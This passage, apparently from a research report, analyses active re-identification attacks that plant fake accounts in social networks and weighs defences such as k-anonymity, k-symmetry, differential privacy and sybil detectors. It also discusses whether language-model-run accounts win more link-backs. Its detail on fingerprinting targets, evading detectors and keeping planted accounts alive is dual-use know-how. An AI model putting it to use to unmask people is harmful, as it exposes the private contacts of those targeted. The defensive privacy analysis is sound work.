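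A more realistic publisher might flip a number of pairs equal to 1% of the links, which is 770,000 on LiveJournal. Nearly all of these flips would add links, since a randomly chosen pair is almost never linked, and each account would gain 0.35 links on average. The seven accounts of the original attack would all keep their exact numbers of links only about 9% of the time. But the links among the planted accounts and the 70 fingerprints would almost certainly remain intact, because they depend on so few of the 9.7 trillion pairs. Light noise would therefore usually stop the original attack on a large network but leave nearly everything a tolerant search needs. The 200-user test cannot settle whether such a search would find the right group among 4.4 million users rather than many near misses.

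### When the publisher releases the graph repeatedly

Researchers who study how communities form or how friendships end need several snapshots of the same network in which each user keeps the same label. *Active Re-identification Attacks on Periodically Released Dynamic Social Graphs* (Chen, Këpuska and colleagues, 2019) showed that these stable labels help an attacker considerably.

An attacker knows when each planted account joined, and anyone with all the snapshots can see when each label first appeared. Suppose the attacker opened two accounts before the second release, one before the third and one before the fifth. A group of four labels that includes one that first appeared in the fourth release cannot be the planted group, however similar its links are. A label that first appeared after the attacker had linked to a target cannot be that target. Later releases also help the attacker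 correct earlier guesses. If the attacker closed one account between two releases, any candidate group that did not lose exactly one member in that interval must be wrong.

The attacker can also adapt after each attempt by finding the targets whose fingerprints left the most doubt and changing one link in each of those fingerprints before the next release.

Chen and colleagues compared this attack with the robust one on artificial networks that began with 200, 400 or 800 users and whose links grew by 5% between releases. At each release, the simulated publisher flipped a number of pairs equal to 0.5% of the number of links and kept the noise from earlier releases. This is a much more realistic way to measure noise than as a share of all pairs. The new attack succeeded at least twice as often as the robust one, and up to three times as often in the first few releases. It also ran almost ten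 times as fast as the snapshots accumulated. On the more slowly growing networks, its average probability of success stayed above one half, a level the robust attack never reached.

In further tests on networks that started with up to 8,000 users, size made little difference, but growth mattered a great deal because new users and their links blur the pattern. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect of growth on Petster, a website for pet owners with 1,898 users in the data. They took a snapshot every six months, and the attack became more successful once the site stopped growing, even though the noise continued to build up. The accumulated noise also harms the research that the data is released for. With fresh noise of 1% per release, the tenth snapshot of an artificial network could differ from the true network in as many as 10% of its links.

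Repeated releases only partly favour long-lived accounts, since the attack deliberately retires a few accounts between releases and replaces them with new ones. This keeps each account's activity low and gives the attacker more dates to search by. But every replacement has to link to all the targets of its predecessor, and the simulation assumes that it always can. On a network where people must approve a contact, the attacker needs either accounts that survive for months or new ones that can persuade the same people to accept them. The attack also links each target to each planted account with a probability of one half, so eight accounts need about four links per target, where Backstrom and colleagues needed at most three. If language models make accounts more durable or more persuasive, they would help most with these demanding versions of the attack. This is an inference, because Chen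 and colleagues did not simulate refusals or removals by the platform.

### Guarantees against one or two planted accounts

Random noise gives no formal guarantee of protection, so it may defeat today's search but fail against a better one. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of a published graph that limit what any attacker of a given kind can do.

Most of these properties are versions of k-anonymity, which requires that each person look the same as at least k − 1 others to an attacker with a particular kind of knowledge. Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua (2018) explain and try to achieve (k,ℓ)-anonymity, the version that deals with planted accounts, in *Anonymising social graphs in the presence of active attackers*. (k,ℓ)-anonymity assumes that the attacker has found up to ℓ planted accounts in the file and knows how many steps each target is from each of them. If the graph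 has this property, the attacker can't identify any target with a probability above 1/k.

Real graphs tend to be (1,1)-anonymous, the lowest level, which means that at least one user is the only one at a particular distance from some other account. On the forum, for example, Farid is the only person five steps away from X3. The method in the 2018 paper adds links until no such user remains, but its guarantee covers only an attacker with one planted account. A later variant, which considers only direct links, extends the guarantee to two planted accounts.

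Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua (2020) explain in *Preventing active re-identification attacks on social graphs via sybil subgraph obfuscation* that this approach is hard to take much further, because a link that makes Ben resemble other users from the viewpoint of one set of accounts is likely to make him unique from that of another. In the test on 200-user graphs, the robust attack with eight accounts was completely effective against three methods of this family.

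This guarantee depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts, since ℓ is the publisher's estimate of how many an attacker can plant without being caught. If model-run accounts evade detection more often than scripted ones, the publisher has to choose a larger ℓ. But the available methods only support ℓ up to two, and the original attack on LiveJournal used seven accounts, so the methods already fall short against an attacker who can keep seven scripted accounts undetected.

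### A guarantee against any number of planted accounts

A graph has k-symmetry if every user has at least k − 1 doubles. Two users are doubles if they could swap places, with other users rearranged as necessary, without changing the pattern of links. The simplest way to get k-symmetry for k = 2 is to publish two copies of the graph side by side under different labels. The attacker then finds two copies of the group of planted accounts, each linked to a different label that could be Ben's.

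Researchers introduced k-symmetry to stop passive attacks, but Mauw and colleagues proved in 2020 that it also works against active ones. An attacker has at most a 1/k probability of identifying any target, however many accounts they have planted. The proof assumes that the attacker has no other information to tell identical patterns apart. An age or department published beside each label could provide that information. For example, an attacker who knows Ben's age could rule out someone with the same pattern who is 20 years older.

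The publisher gives every account doubles, including the fake ones, so it does not need to know which accounts are fake, how many there are or how convincingly they behave. A language model therefore can't weaken the 1/k limit by making the fake accounts harder to detect or more popular.

An algorithm called K-Match produces such graphs without duplicating the whole graph. It divides the users into k groups of equal size, adding dummy users if necessary, and arranges them in a table with one column per group. Users in the same row become one another's doubles. For every link between two users, the algorithm adds the corresponding links between their doubles, so the number of links can grow by a factor of up to k. In tests on random 200-user graphs, with k set to 2, 5 or 8, K-Match consistently stopped the robust attack with eight planted accounts.

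The method makes a graph much less useful for research. It hardly changed the ranking of users by number of links, but it distorted measures of clustering (how often two of a person's contacts are also linked to each other) more than the weaker method that Mauw and colleagues used for comparison. Two years earlier, the same three authors had noted that graphs altered for k-automorphism, the property K-Match was designed to provide, tend to be useless for analysis. They have not shown that the method would do less damage to a large real network.

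An attacker who can't tell which label belongs to a person may still learn who that person is in contact with. In the example with two copies of the forum, the outsider can't tell which of two labels is Ben. But in both copies, the label with Ben's fingerprint is linked to the label with Carla's, so the outsider knows that Ben and Carla are in contact. K-Match makes such conclusions less certain, because some of the links in its output are false. Still, k-symmetry by itself guarantees only that the attacker can't be sure which label belongs to whom.

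### Deleting a few links

Because strong guarantees damage the data so much, some researchers first set a limit on the damage. In *Utility-aware Social Network Anonymization using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), the publisher may delete up to a fixed number of links and tries to leave as few unique users as possible. A user is unique if nobody else has both the same number of links and the same number of triangles (groups of three users who are all linked to one another).

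How well this works depends on how accurate the attacker's information is. *Fuzzy k-anonymity in complex networks* (de Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2026) used the same two numbers on 39 real networks, but allowed for an attacker whose information is slightly out of date. If the attacker's numbers may be off by 5%, about 64% of the users who were unique become indistinguishable from at least one other user, even if the publisher changes nothing. The researchers then deleted up to 5% of the links in 12 of the networks. Their best algorithm raised the number of protected users by only 12% on average against an attacker with exact knowledge, but protected at least 99% against one whose numbers may be off by 10%.

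The published graphs remained quite accurate. Most measured properties, including typical distances and community structure, changed by less than 5%. The list of the 100 most central users was less stable, and even random deletions changed it.

This is encouraging for publishers who fear passive attacks, but much less so for those who fear planted accounts. An attacker who plants accounts knows exactly which of them are linked to the target, so doesn't have to estimate the target's total number of links. Two users with equal numbers of links and triangles can still have different fingerprints. Deletions also damage some fingerprints, but if the publisher removed 5% of links at random, 86% of targets with a three-link fingerprint would keep all three links.

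Who runs the accounts may matter indirectly here. Some networks show a user's contact list only to that user's contacts. A planted account that a target has accepted could read the list and bring the attacker's knowledge up to date. But an attacker who can read the list has less need of the published graph, at least to learn about that person.

### Differential privacy for links

Differential privacy requires that the publisher would have been almost as likely to produce the same file if one piece of the original data had been missing. To achieve this, the publisher adds random noise, either to the graph itself or to the statistics used to build a new one. The method does not try to make people in the file look alike.

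For links, the definition compares two graphs, G and G′, that differ in a single link. A randomised method A is ε-differentially private if, for every set Y of possible outputs,

Pr[A(G) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(G′) ∈ Y].

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller budget means more noise. With ε = 1, the presence of a link between Ben and Carla can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 9, the limit is about 8,100 times, which gives very little protection.

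The inequality has to hold whatever the rest of the graph looks like, even if the attacker knows every other link. The limit it sets therefore does not depend on how many of the other accounts are planted, who runs them or whether anyone has noticed them. If an attacker has found Ben, Carla and all the planted accounts in the file, the same limit applies to what the file reveals about the one link between Ben and Carla.

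However, the protection covers each link separately, and the budget for a group of m links grows to mε. At ε = 1, a person's 20 links together have an effective budget of 20, so the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of up to e²⁰, about 485 million, depending on whether those links are in the graph. Budgets also add up when a publisher releases the same network repeatedly.

Links in a social network also depend on one another. *SoK* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026), a survey and benchmark of differentially private graph release, describes two separate communities that become connected through one new link, after which more links between them are likely to follow. Even if the published graph hides the first link perfectly, the later ones suggest that it existed. The inequality still holds, but the guarantee is weaker than people tend to assume, because it limits what one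 link adds to the file and not what the attacker can infer from all the others. D'Silva and colleagues regard this problem as unresolved.

They also measured how much the protection reduces the data's usefulness, running eight methods on four social networks with between 4,039 and 58,228 users, at 12 privacy budgets from 0.5 to 20. Most methods reproduced the overall density and the distribution of links per user fairly well, though small budgets tended to produce too many links. Rankings of the most important users also survived in most cases. But with most methods, the communities found in the private graph matched the original ones no better than chance, even at the weakest privacy settings, so the published graph would be of little use for studying communities.

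Even with the noise, a program that looked only at the released graph predicted whether two people were linked with about 60% accuracy on the smallest network. A separate attack, which tried to reconstruct the whole graph, cut the error in the released version from around 140% to 79% for most methods. Both results hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 9. D'Silva and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploit dependence between links and call this a substantial loss of privacy. They may be right, but 60% accuracy doesn't show that any method violated its privacy guarantee. The paper's formula allows accuracy ten percentage points above guessing for any ε above about 0.18.

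D'Silva and colleagues list fake accounts among the threats to private graphs, but the attackers in their tests had none. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well planted accounts would work against these eight methods.

### Differential privacy for whole users

A stronger version protects a person together with all their links. The two graphs in the definition then differ in one user, so the file must look almost the same whether or not Ben ever joined. This would hide both Ben's fingerprint and his real contacts, again regardless of who runs the accounts that contacted him.

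Protecting whole users requires far more noise than protecting single links, because one user may in principle be linked to everybody. If LiveJournal published only its total number of links at ε = 1, the standard method would change the total by about 1 on average to protect single links, and by about 4.4 million to protect whole users. The larger change is about 6% of the 77 million total, which is still tolerable. Publishing the number of triangles would require much more noise, because one user could belong to as many as 9.7 trillion of them. Noise on that scale exceeds the number of triangles that 77 million links could form in any arrangement.

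More refined methods reduce the noise, but publishing a whole graph remains difficult. D'Silva and colleagues examined four methods. One removes users at random and adds new ones with random links. To meet the privacy condition, it has to remove almost all the original users, even in a graph of 200 users with an ε of 100, which is an extremely weak privacy guarantee. A related method removes most of the links instead. A third produces graphs with far too many links.

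*PrivDPR* (2025) was the best of the four. It builds an artificial graph from a noisy version of PageRank, a score for how prominent each user is. It preserved most of the measured properties well, but it needs so much graphics memory that it can't handle large networks. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that existing methods for protecting whole users are not accurate enough for practical use.

### Synthetic graphs

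PrivDPR is one of a family of methods that publish a synthetic graph, an artificial one that resembles the original in certain respects. The publisher might measure how many links people have and how often their contacts know one another, then generate a new graph with similar figures. If the artificial users don't correspond to particular real users, the attacker can't find the planted accounts or the targets linked to them. Mauw and colleagues therefore treat active attacks as a threat to altered versions of the original graph but not to synthetic graphs.

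Publishing a synthetic graph is not guaranteed to stop the attack, though. Some methods produce a graph in which every label still stands for a particular user, and D'Silva and colleagues assumed such a correspondence when they tested the link-level methods. A generator that learns from the original graph may also memorise parts of it, a risk that they say research on graph generators has largely overlooked. An unusual planted pattern might then reappear in the output, but this is an inference, since they did not plant any patterns in their benchmark.

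A differentially private generator limits this kind of leakage if it is implemented correctly. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) describes a way to check. The auditor runs the generator on two graphs that differ in one link and tries to tell from the outputs which graph was the input. The success rate gives a lower bound on the generator's actual privacy loss, which the auditor can compare with the privacy budget its designers claim. The test requires no assumptions about the attacker's accounts. But passing it doesn't prove that a generator is safe, because a cleverer attack may still succeed.

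### Releasing only statistics

The most cautious publisher withholds the graph and releases only results, such as the average number of contacts or the speed at which a rumour spread. An attacker then has no file to search for a planted pattern. But exact statistics can still reveal information about individuals. If a publisher reports the total number of links before and after Ben joins, and nothing else has changed, the difference is his number of contacts.

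Publishers often set a minimum group size, for example by refusing to report an average for fewer than ten people. Unlike differential privacy, the protection this rule gives depends heavily on how many planted accounts go unnoticed. An attacker who runs nine of the ten accounts in a group can subtract their known links from the total to find how many the tenth person has. If language models made it easier to maintain many accounts in a small community, they would weaken the rule even if the attack itself did not improve.

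Adding noise to the results solves this problem but reduces accuracy again. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) considers publishers who want to report only how well different fraud detectors perform on a confidential graph. It finds that even this can endanger privacy and tests two remedies. The publisher can split the graph into parts, run the detector on each and release a noisy summary, or run the detector on a private synthetic graph. Both remedies trade one error for another. For instance, splitting the graph into more parts reduces the noise needed to hide any one person but cuts more of the links the detector uses to recognise fraud.

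## What held back attackers who used scripted accounts?

The defences described so far apply to a finished graph. To get planted accounts into that graph, an attacker has to open them, keep them open until the publisher copies the network and, on many networks, persuade people to accept them. Narayanan and Shmatikov expected large attacks to fail at this stage. They argued in 2009 that fake accounts are hard to create in bulk, that real users have no reason to link back to them, and that many networks disclose only mutual links.

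The difficulty of creating accounts matters most to someone who wants to identify a large part of a network. Narayanan and Shmatikov were thinking of tens of thousands of planted accounts. In the LiveJournal simulation, seven accounts identified 70 people, so at that rate identifying half a million would take 50,000 accounts. Creating even thousands of fake subscribers in a phone network, for example, would be prohibitively expensive or impossible. But the difficulty hardly affects an attacker who needs only seven accounts to identify 70 people.

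Narayanan and Shmatikov accepted that a small active attack could still start a large passive one. The planted accounts would identify a few people, called seeds, and the attacker would work outwards from them by comparing the published graph with another network whose users are named. In a passive attack of this kind, they compared a pseudonymised Twitter graph with Flickr and identified a third of the people who verifiably used both sites, with an error rate of 12%.

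Later research suggests that opening a handful of accounts was not much of an obstacle. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues argued in *The Socialbot Network* (2011) that an attacker could automate nearly the whole process. They cited a study that found people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, for $1 per thousand. *Rethinking (k,ℓ)-anonymity in social graphs* (2017) calls it fairly easy to plant accounts unnoticed, because platforms want registration to be trivial and are reluctant to lock out real people by mistake.

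Facebook disabled more than 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most within minutes of their creation, according to *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020). Yet the fakes that got through still made up roughly 5% of its monthly active users. The harder problems for a small attack were therefore getting real people to connect with its accounts and keeping every account from being disabled.

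### Which releases require link-backs

Backstrom and colleagues argued that planted accounts can pass for ordinary users in an undirected graph, even if nobody links back to them. But such accounts stand out in a directed graph, where the lack of incoming links is visible. Among the 5.3 million LiveJournal users that Narayanan and Shmatikov examined, every group of seven linked in a chain had at least one incoming link from outside.

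However, that check finds only groups with no incoming links at all. Seven accounts with an average of 40 links each to real users have 280 such links. If each link has only a 1% chance of being returned, independently of the others, there is about a 6% chance that none is returned, so the check would miss the planted accounts about 94% of the time. The publisher could instead look for groups with only a few incoming links. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought that more sophisticated methods might work as long as few real users link back, but they did not try one, so it is unclear how many innocent groups such a search would flag.

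How much an attacker needs link-backs therefore depends on what the publisher releases.

| Published graph | Example | Role of link-backs | If nobody links back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, with a link after one-way contact | E-mail graph that links two people if either wrote to the other | Unnecessary | The attack works, and only the publisher's own records show that the contact was one-sided |
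| Directed | Graph of follows | Help with concealment | The attack works, but the planted group stands out |
| Mutual links only | Friendships that both people confirmed | Indispensable | The file contains no links to the targets, so the attack fails |

### How real people responded to scripted accounts

Boshmaf and colleagues tested the assumption that real users would not link back. With their university ethics board's approval, they ran 102 scripted accounts on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011. Facebook was a hard test because people used it mostly to keep in touch with friends and family, and a friendship required the other person's consent. The accounts had invented profiles, and a program filled their status updates with random quotations from a website.

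The accounts first sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 976 (19.3%) accepted. Over the next six weeks they sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 1,921 of these (54.6%) accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching 80% among users who had the most. Another 331 people sent the accounts requests unprompted. At the end, the accounts had 3,055 real friends.

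Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore underestimated how often real users would link back to fake accounts, at least on Facebook in 2011. A fifth of complete strangers accepted friend requests from the scripted accounts, even though the accounts could not hold a conversation.

Scripted accounts on Renren, a Facebook-like Chinese network with 120 million users, did only slightly better with their friend requests. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,000 fake accounts that Renren had caught with 1,000 real ones. People accepted 26% of the fakes' requests, against 79% of those from real users. Most of the fakes were used for advertising, and they had complete profiles with attractive photographs. They also targeted popular users, who tend to be less careful about whom they accept.

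An attack on a network with mutual links is sensitive to these rates because a fingerprint often consists of several links. Suppose three planted accounts each send a request to the same target, who decides on each independently.

| Acceptance rate | Target accepts all three | Target accepts at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3% (random Facebook users) | 0.7% | 47% |
| 26% (fake accounts on Renren) | 1.8% | 59% |
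| 54.6% (Facebook, friends of friends) | 16% | 91% |
| 80% (Facebook, many mutual friends) | 51% | 99% |

The attacker does not need all three acceptances. The attacker can see who accepted each planted account, so whatever links a target has on the day the graph is copied can serve as a fingerprint, provided that no other user has the same one. But at a 19.3% acceptance rate, only about 33 of 70 targets would have a link to any planted account, and about 26 of those would have exactly one. With seven planted accounts, those 26 would have to share seven possible fingerprints. These estimates assume that each acceptance is independent. Someone who accepts one stranger is probably more likely to accept another, which would make complete fingerprints more common and leave more people with no link at all.

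The accounts in the Facebook and Renren experiments could befriend anyone who was willing, while a de-anonymiser wants particular people, so the measured rates don't quite match what an attacker needs. The rate for random users applies best to a target with no connection to the planted accounts. To get the higher rates, the attacker would first have to befriend people around each target, which takes more time and gives more people a chance to report the accounts.

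### How refusals expose an account

Yang and colleagues used the low acceptance rate to catch fakes. They also found that fakes sent requests much more often than real users, and that the fakes' contacts rarely knew one another. A rule based on these three signs caught nearly 99% of the fakes in their sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren began using an adaptive version in August 2010 and had banned about 100,000 accounts with its help by February 2011.

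On a network with mutual links, every refusal leaves the target without a link to the planted account and makes the account look more like a fake. The frequency of requests is less of a problem, because a planted account that needs a few dozen contacts can send requests less often than an advertiser who wants thousands. The account's contacts also sometimes know one another, since people often become targets because somebody suspects a connection between them. This is an inference, as nobody at Renren was looking for de-anonymisers.

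Platforms hesitate to ban accounts on weak evidence because even a small error rate can affect many users. At the sample's 0.5% error rate, Renren would have wrongly flagged about 600,000 real people among its 120 million users. It tuned its thresholds over time and may have made far fewer errors than that.

Facebook's defences did little to stop the experiment by Boshmaf and colleagues. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, apparently because users had reported them as spam, and the researchers saw no sign that it had recognised an organised campaign. All 20 had female profiles. Random users accepted requests from female profiles more often than from male ones (22.3% against 15.9%).

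In a pilot study, Facebook blocked 14 of 15 accounts, which posted no status updates and did not link to one another. The later accounts posted random quotations and linked to one another. Boshmaf and colleagues believe these changes made the accounts seem more human, so fewer people reported them. This is plausible, but the pilot was tiny and they made both changes at once. If the quotations did protect the accounts, a program that writes sensible posts might protect them better, though an experiment with scripts can't show this.

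Detection has improved since then. Breuer and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, found that an account's overall refusal rate was a poor way to spot fakes on Facebook, because many fakes were seldom or never refused. Their method, SybilEdge, uses data on which people an account sends friend requests to and how each of them responds. Some users are eight times as likely to accept a real person as a fake, so an acceptance from one of them is good evidence that a new account is real, while an acceptance from someone who accepts everybody is no evidence at all. Fakes and real users also tend to approach different people, so SybilEdge can start to distinguish them before anyone responds.

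SybilEdge needs only a few friend requests from a new account to assess it. Given one new fake and one new real user, it ranks the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time. An attacker with fixed targets can't choose people who accept everyone, so SybilEdge should be a more serious obstacle than any the accounts of 2011 faced. But if a careful target accepts a planted account, the account gains a link and also looks more credible to the platform. Breuer and colleagues did not test SybilEdge on accounts meant to reach a few specific people.

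### Defences that look for a bottleneck

Other defences use only the pattern of links. They assume that an attacker can create any number of fakes and link them to each other, but can obtain few links between fakes and honest users, which the literature calls attack edges. Because there are so few attack edges, someone who starts from a real user and follows links at random will quickly reach most parts of the honest network but will seldom cross into a large group of fakes.

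*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) turned this idea into a test that one user can apply to another. Each user sends a long route through the network, and a real user accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. The routes are random, but any route that enters a user's account by a given link always leaves by the same other link. Routes that leave the group of fakes over the same attack edge therefore merge and follow one path from then on. Each point on a route can be used to verify only one account, so the length of this path limits how many fakes can pass.

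SybilGuard set only a loose limit on fakes, accepting nearly 2,000 per attack edge in a simulated network with a million users. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, describes its successor, which uses many short routes in place of one long one and accepted only about ten per attack edge.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, presents SybilRank, a method for platforms to rank their users. It starts by giving points, called trust, to some users whom staff have checked. In each round, every user divides their trust equally among their contacts. The process stops after about log n rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges. SybilRank then divides each user's trust by their number of links, and staff inspect the users with the lowest scores.

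This worked well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with 5% of the accounts that users reported. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking those reports, so a more accurate list of suspected fakes saved them a good deal of work.

SybilLimit allows on the order of log n fakes for each attack edge (a link between a fake and an honest user), so the total grows with the number of these links. Similarly, if there are g attack edges, on the order of g log n fakes can outrank real users in SybilRank. Mauw and colleagues mistakenly took log n to be the limit for the whole network when they argued that a small planted group would slip past such defences.

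The correction strengthens Mauw and colleagues' argument. On a network with mutual links, an attacker who identifies 70 people must have at least 70 attack edges, one for each person. At ten fakes per edge, SybilLimit's guarantee would tolerate 700 fakes, and the attacker has seven. A better method of the same kind would not solve the problem either, because Yu and colleagues proved that any defence based on how quickly random walks spread through the network must tolerate at least some constant number of fakes per attack edge.

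The method may accept fewer fakes than its upper limit allows, so it might still catch some planted accounts. However, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many links to real users can rank as real under any defence based on the social graph. They simulated 5,000 fakes on a sample of Facebook, with 1,500 links to real users, or 0.3 per fake on average. Even with so few links, a random real user outranked a random fake only 70% of the time. Planted accounts with dozens of accepted links would be much better connected than these fakes.

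If no real user links back to a planted group, no trust can reach it, because SybilRank considers only mutual links. In directed networks, link-backs therefore help attackers evade the platform's ranking as well as the publisher's search. But a platform could not simply ban every account without trust, because many real newcomers have no mutual links either.

Fake accounts in actual use often linked mainly to real users, rather than forming a large cluster with few links to real users. Yang and colleagues examined about 660,000 fakes that Renren had banned and found that about 80% had no link to any other fake. (The paper's introduction puts the share at over 70%.) The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users. Most links within the group arose by accident, when software looking for popular users happened to pick another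 fake.

Attackers deliberately link planted accounts to one another, but a detector that looks for tight clusters would probably miss them too. Yang and colleagues point out that such detectors need a group with more internal links than external ones. In the walk-based attack, seven accounts have on average 13.5 links among themselves and, at 40 contacts each, 280 to real users. Such a detector would easily find only the cut-based attack, which has few external links.

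*Íntegro* (2015) warns that attackers can use simple social engineering to invalidate the assumption that real users rarely befriend fakes. Its method, also called Íntegro, therefore predicts which real users are likely to accept fakes and gives less weight to their links. Boshmaf (2016) reports that its precision on Tuenti was up to ten times that of SybilRank. The method should work best against fakes that befriend whoever is most likely to accept them. If a de-anonymiser's targets are normally cautious people, the method will not flag them, and their links will keep their full weight.

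### Searching the graph before release

A publisher can act on much weaker evidence than a platform can, because deleting seven innocent users from a file of 4.4 million closes nobody's account and hardly changes most research results. It could, for instance, remove every group that looks like the one Narayanan and Shmatikov searched for. On the LiveJournal graph this would have deleted no real users, because none of them formed such a group.

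But a publisher that does not run the network may have less data for detecting scripted accounts. The detector on Renren used records of friend requests, including refused ones, that only the company had. A university that has received or collected a list of links can't see who refused whom, and may not know when an account opened or from where.

*Spectrum based fraud detection in social networks*, by Ying, Wu and Barbara, presents what seems to be the closest existing method, designed to detect "random link attacks". In these attacks, one person creates several false identities, makes them interact with one another and then uses them to contact ordinary members, for example to send spam. The method calculates coordinates for each user from the whole table of links, so that members of the same community usually end up close together. An account that has contacted people at random has neighbours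 all over the network, and its coordinates reflect this.

The method needs only the links, so a publisher could run it on a graph before release. It would probably work less well against accounts planted to re-identify people, because their targets are not chosen at random and may all belong to one company or one patients' forum. Seven accounts with a few dozen contacts each also leave much weaker traces than a spammer who writes to thousands. Both points are inferences, since no one appears to have published a test of this or any similar method on such accounts. No publisher seems to have described searching its own data for them either.

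Mauw and colleagues proposed in 2020 that publishers give every account doubles. A publisher that does this does not need to search for attackers' accounts, but the data it publishes is less accurate.

### Keeping every account alive

After obtaining the necessary links, an attacker still has to keep the accounts until the publisher copies the network. If each of seven accounts has a 0.9 probability of surviving, independently of the others, the probability that all seven survive is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the attacker would lose at least one account more than half the time.

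| Chance that one account survives | All 7 survive | All 48 survive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 93% | 62% |

The first row is close to what happened on Facebook in 2011, where 82 of the 102 accounts lasted the experiment's eight weeks. The right-hand column shows how hard it is to plant the 48 accounts that would guarantee a unique pattern on a network the size of LiveJournal. To have a 90% chance of keeping all seven accounts, an attacker would need each one to have a 98.5% chance of surviving.

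Accounts run by the same person may not survive or fail independently, because a platform that catches one may follow its links to the rest and remove them too. If each account's individual risk stays the same, this raises the chance that all seven survive, to at most 90% in the middle row, but also the chance that the attacker loses them all at once.

Losing even one account can leave most of the targets without a unique fingerprint. Suppose seven accounts mark 63 people, using every possible fingerprint of one, two or three accounts, and the platform removes X7. The person whose fingerprint was {X7} no longer has any link to the group. Someone with {X1, X7} now has the same fingerprint as someone with {X1}, and someone with {X1, X2, X7} the same as someone with {X1, X2}. In total, 42 people end up in 21 indistinguishable pairs, and only 20 of the 63 still have a unique fingerprint.

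The attacker may also fail to find the remaining accounts. Even Mauw and colleagues, who designed their search to tolerate noise, assume that all the planted accounts are still in the file. An attacker who notices the ban can search for the other six instead. The attacker can also choose fingerprints from the start that stay distinct if an account is lost, but, as with noise, this means marking fewer people.

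The attacker's accounts also have to last until the publisher copies the network, and outsiders rarely know when that will happen. If accounts had continued to disappear at the rate of the Facebook experiment, each would have had a 24% chance of lasting a year, and a given seven would have had about a one in 20,000 chance of all lasting. The true rate may well fall once an account stops sending requests to strangers, because those requests led users to report it. The attacker can also replace lost accounts, but each replacement has to approach the same targets again, and on Facebook four out of five strangers did not accept.

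## Do people accept and link back to accounts run by language models?

In 2011, about one in five strangers on Facebook accepted a friend request from a scripted account that could post only random quotations. An account run by a language model might do better, because it can write a sensible introduction, comment on people's posts and keep up a conversation for weeks. But nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how often unsuspecting users of a real network accept connection requests from model-run accounts, let alone comparing that rate with the rate for scripted accounts on the same network.

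Most of the evidence is about whether people mistake a model-run account for a human, or whether its posts change their minds. Neither creates a link in a graph of friendships or follows. Someone may believe that an account belongs to a nurse in Ohio, and even adopt her opinion on vaccines, without following her. People also follow accounts they know to be automated, such as those that post earthquake alerts. In a graph of messages, however, a reply is itself a link back, so an account only has to get people to answer.

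### An experiment that counted follows

The nearest thing to a measurement is *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 US presidential election and put them into online sessions of 10 to 28. In each of three rounds, participants rated how far they believed a political statement, gave a reason, read three responses and could then change their rating. In the treatment group, one of the three responses came from a bot built on GPT-4o-mini, which was told whether the statement was true and fitted its argument to the participant's likely taste in news sources and style. Participants then saw six responses, including the bot's, and had to follow three of the six respondents.

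Of the people in the treatment group, 70.2% followed the bot at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. Somebody who picked three of the six accounts at random each time would have had an 87.5% chance of following the bot at least once. The two percentages imply that, on average, participants followed the bot in between 49% and 60% of rounds, compared with 50% by chance, so the bot was at best slightly more popular than the alternatives. But people were much more consistent than chance would predict. About 38% followed the bot every time and 30% never did, while random picking would give 12.5% for each.

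Participants also gave up nothing by following the bot, and the rules required them to follow somebody. A Facebook user can ignore a friend request, and accepting one may let a stranger see their photographs and contacts. The experiment didn't include a bot that posted stock replies, so it can't show whether participants followed the bot because of the model's writing or would have followed any account that gave correct answers.

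One result bears on the attack because it shows that suspicion doesn't always prevent a link. The researchers had warned everyone that a bot might take part, and 51% of the treatment group later said that they had interacted with one, against 22% of the control group, which had none. Since 70.2% of the treatment group had followed the bot, at least a fifth must have both followed it and believed that they had met a bot, though they may not have known which participant it was.

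### Why nobody has measured acceptance

A direct test would need about 830 requests from each kind of account to distinguish an acceptance rate of 25% from the 19.3% found in 2011 by the usual statistical standards. Boshmaf and colleagues sent more than 5,000 requests to random users. Sample size is probably less of an obstacle than the platforms' rules, which forbid bot accounts, and the ethics of deceiving people who have not agreed to take part.

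Data on follows have also become harder to get. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested advertisements that asked people on X to follow one of two health accounts. The researchers could not collect the follows through X's new programming interface, a task they describe as trivial with the old one, so they asked the account holders for their follower lists. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention declined, but a group called Those Nerdy Girls agreed. Its list showed three new followers, for conversion rates of 0.03% for a neutral advertisement and 0.01% for a persuasive one. These rates suggest that people rarely follow an account merely because somebody asks them to, but they are weak evidence about planted accounts, because an advertisement is much less personal than a friend request.

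### Fake accounts that talked to each other

Without an experiment, the next best evidence is what happened to model-run accounts already deployed on real networks. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early case of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites and apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts. Some accounts revealed themselves by posting ChatGPT's standard refusals, which begin with a reminder that it is an AI language model, so presumably nobody was reading the posts before they went out.

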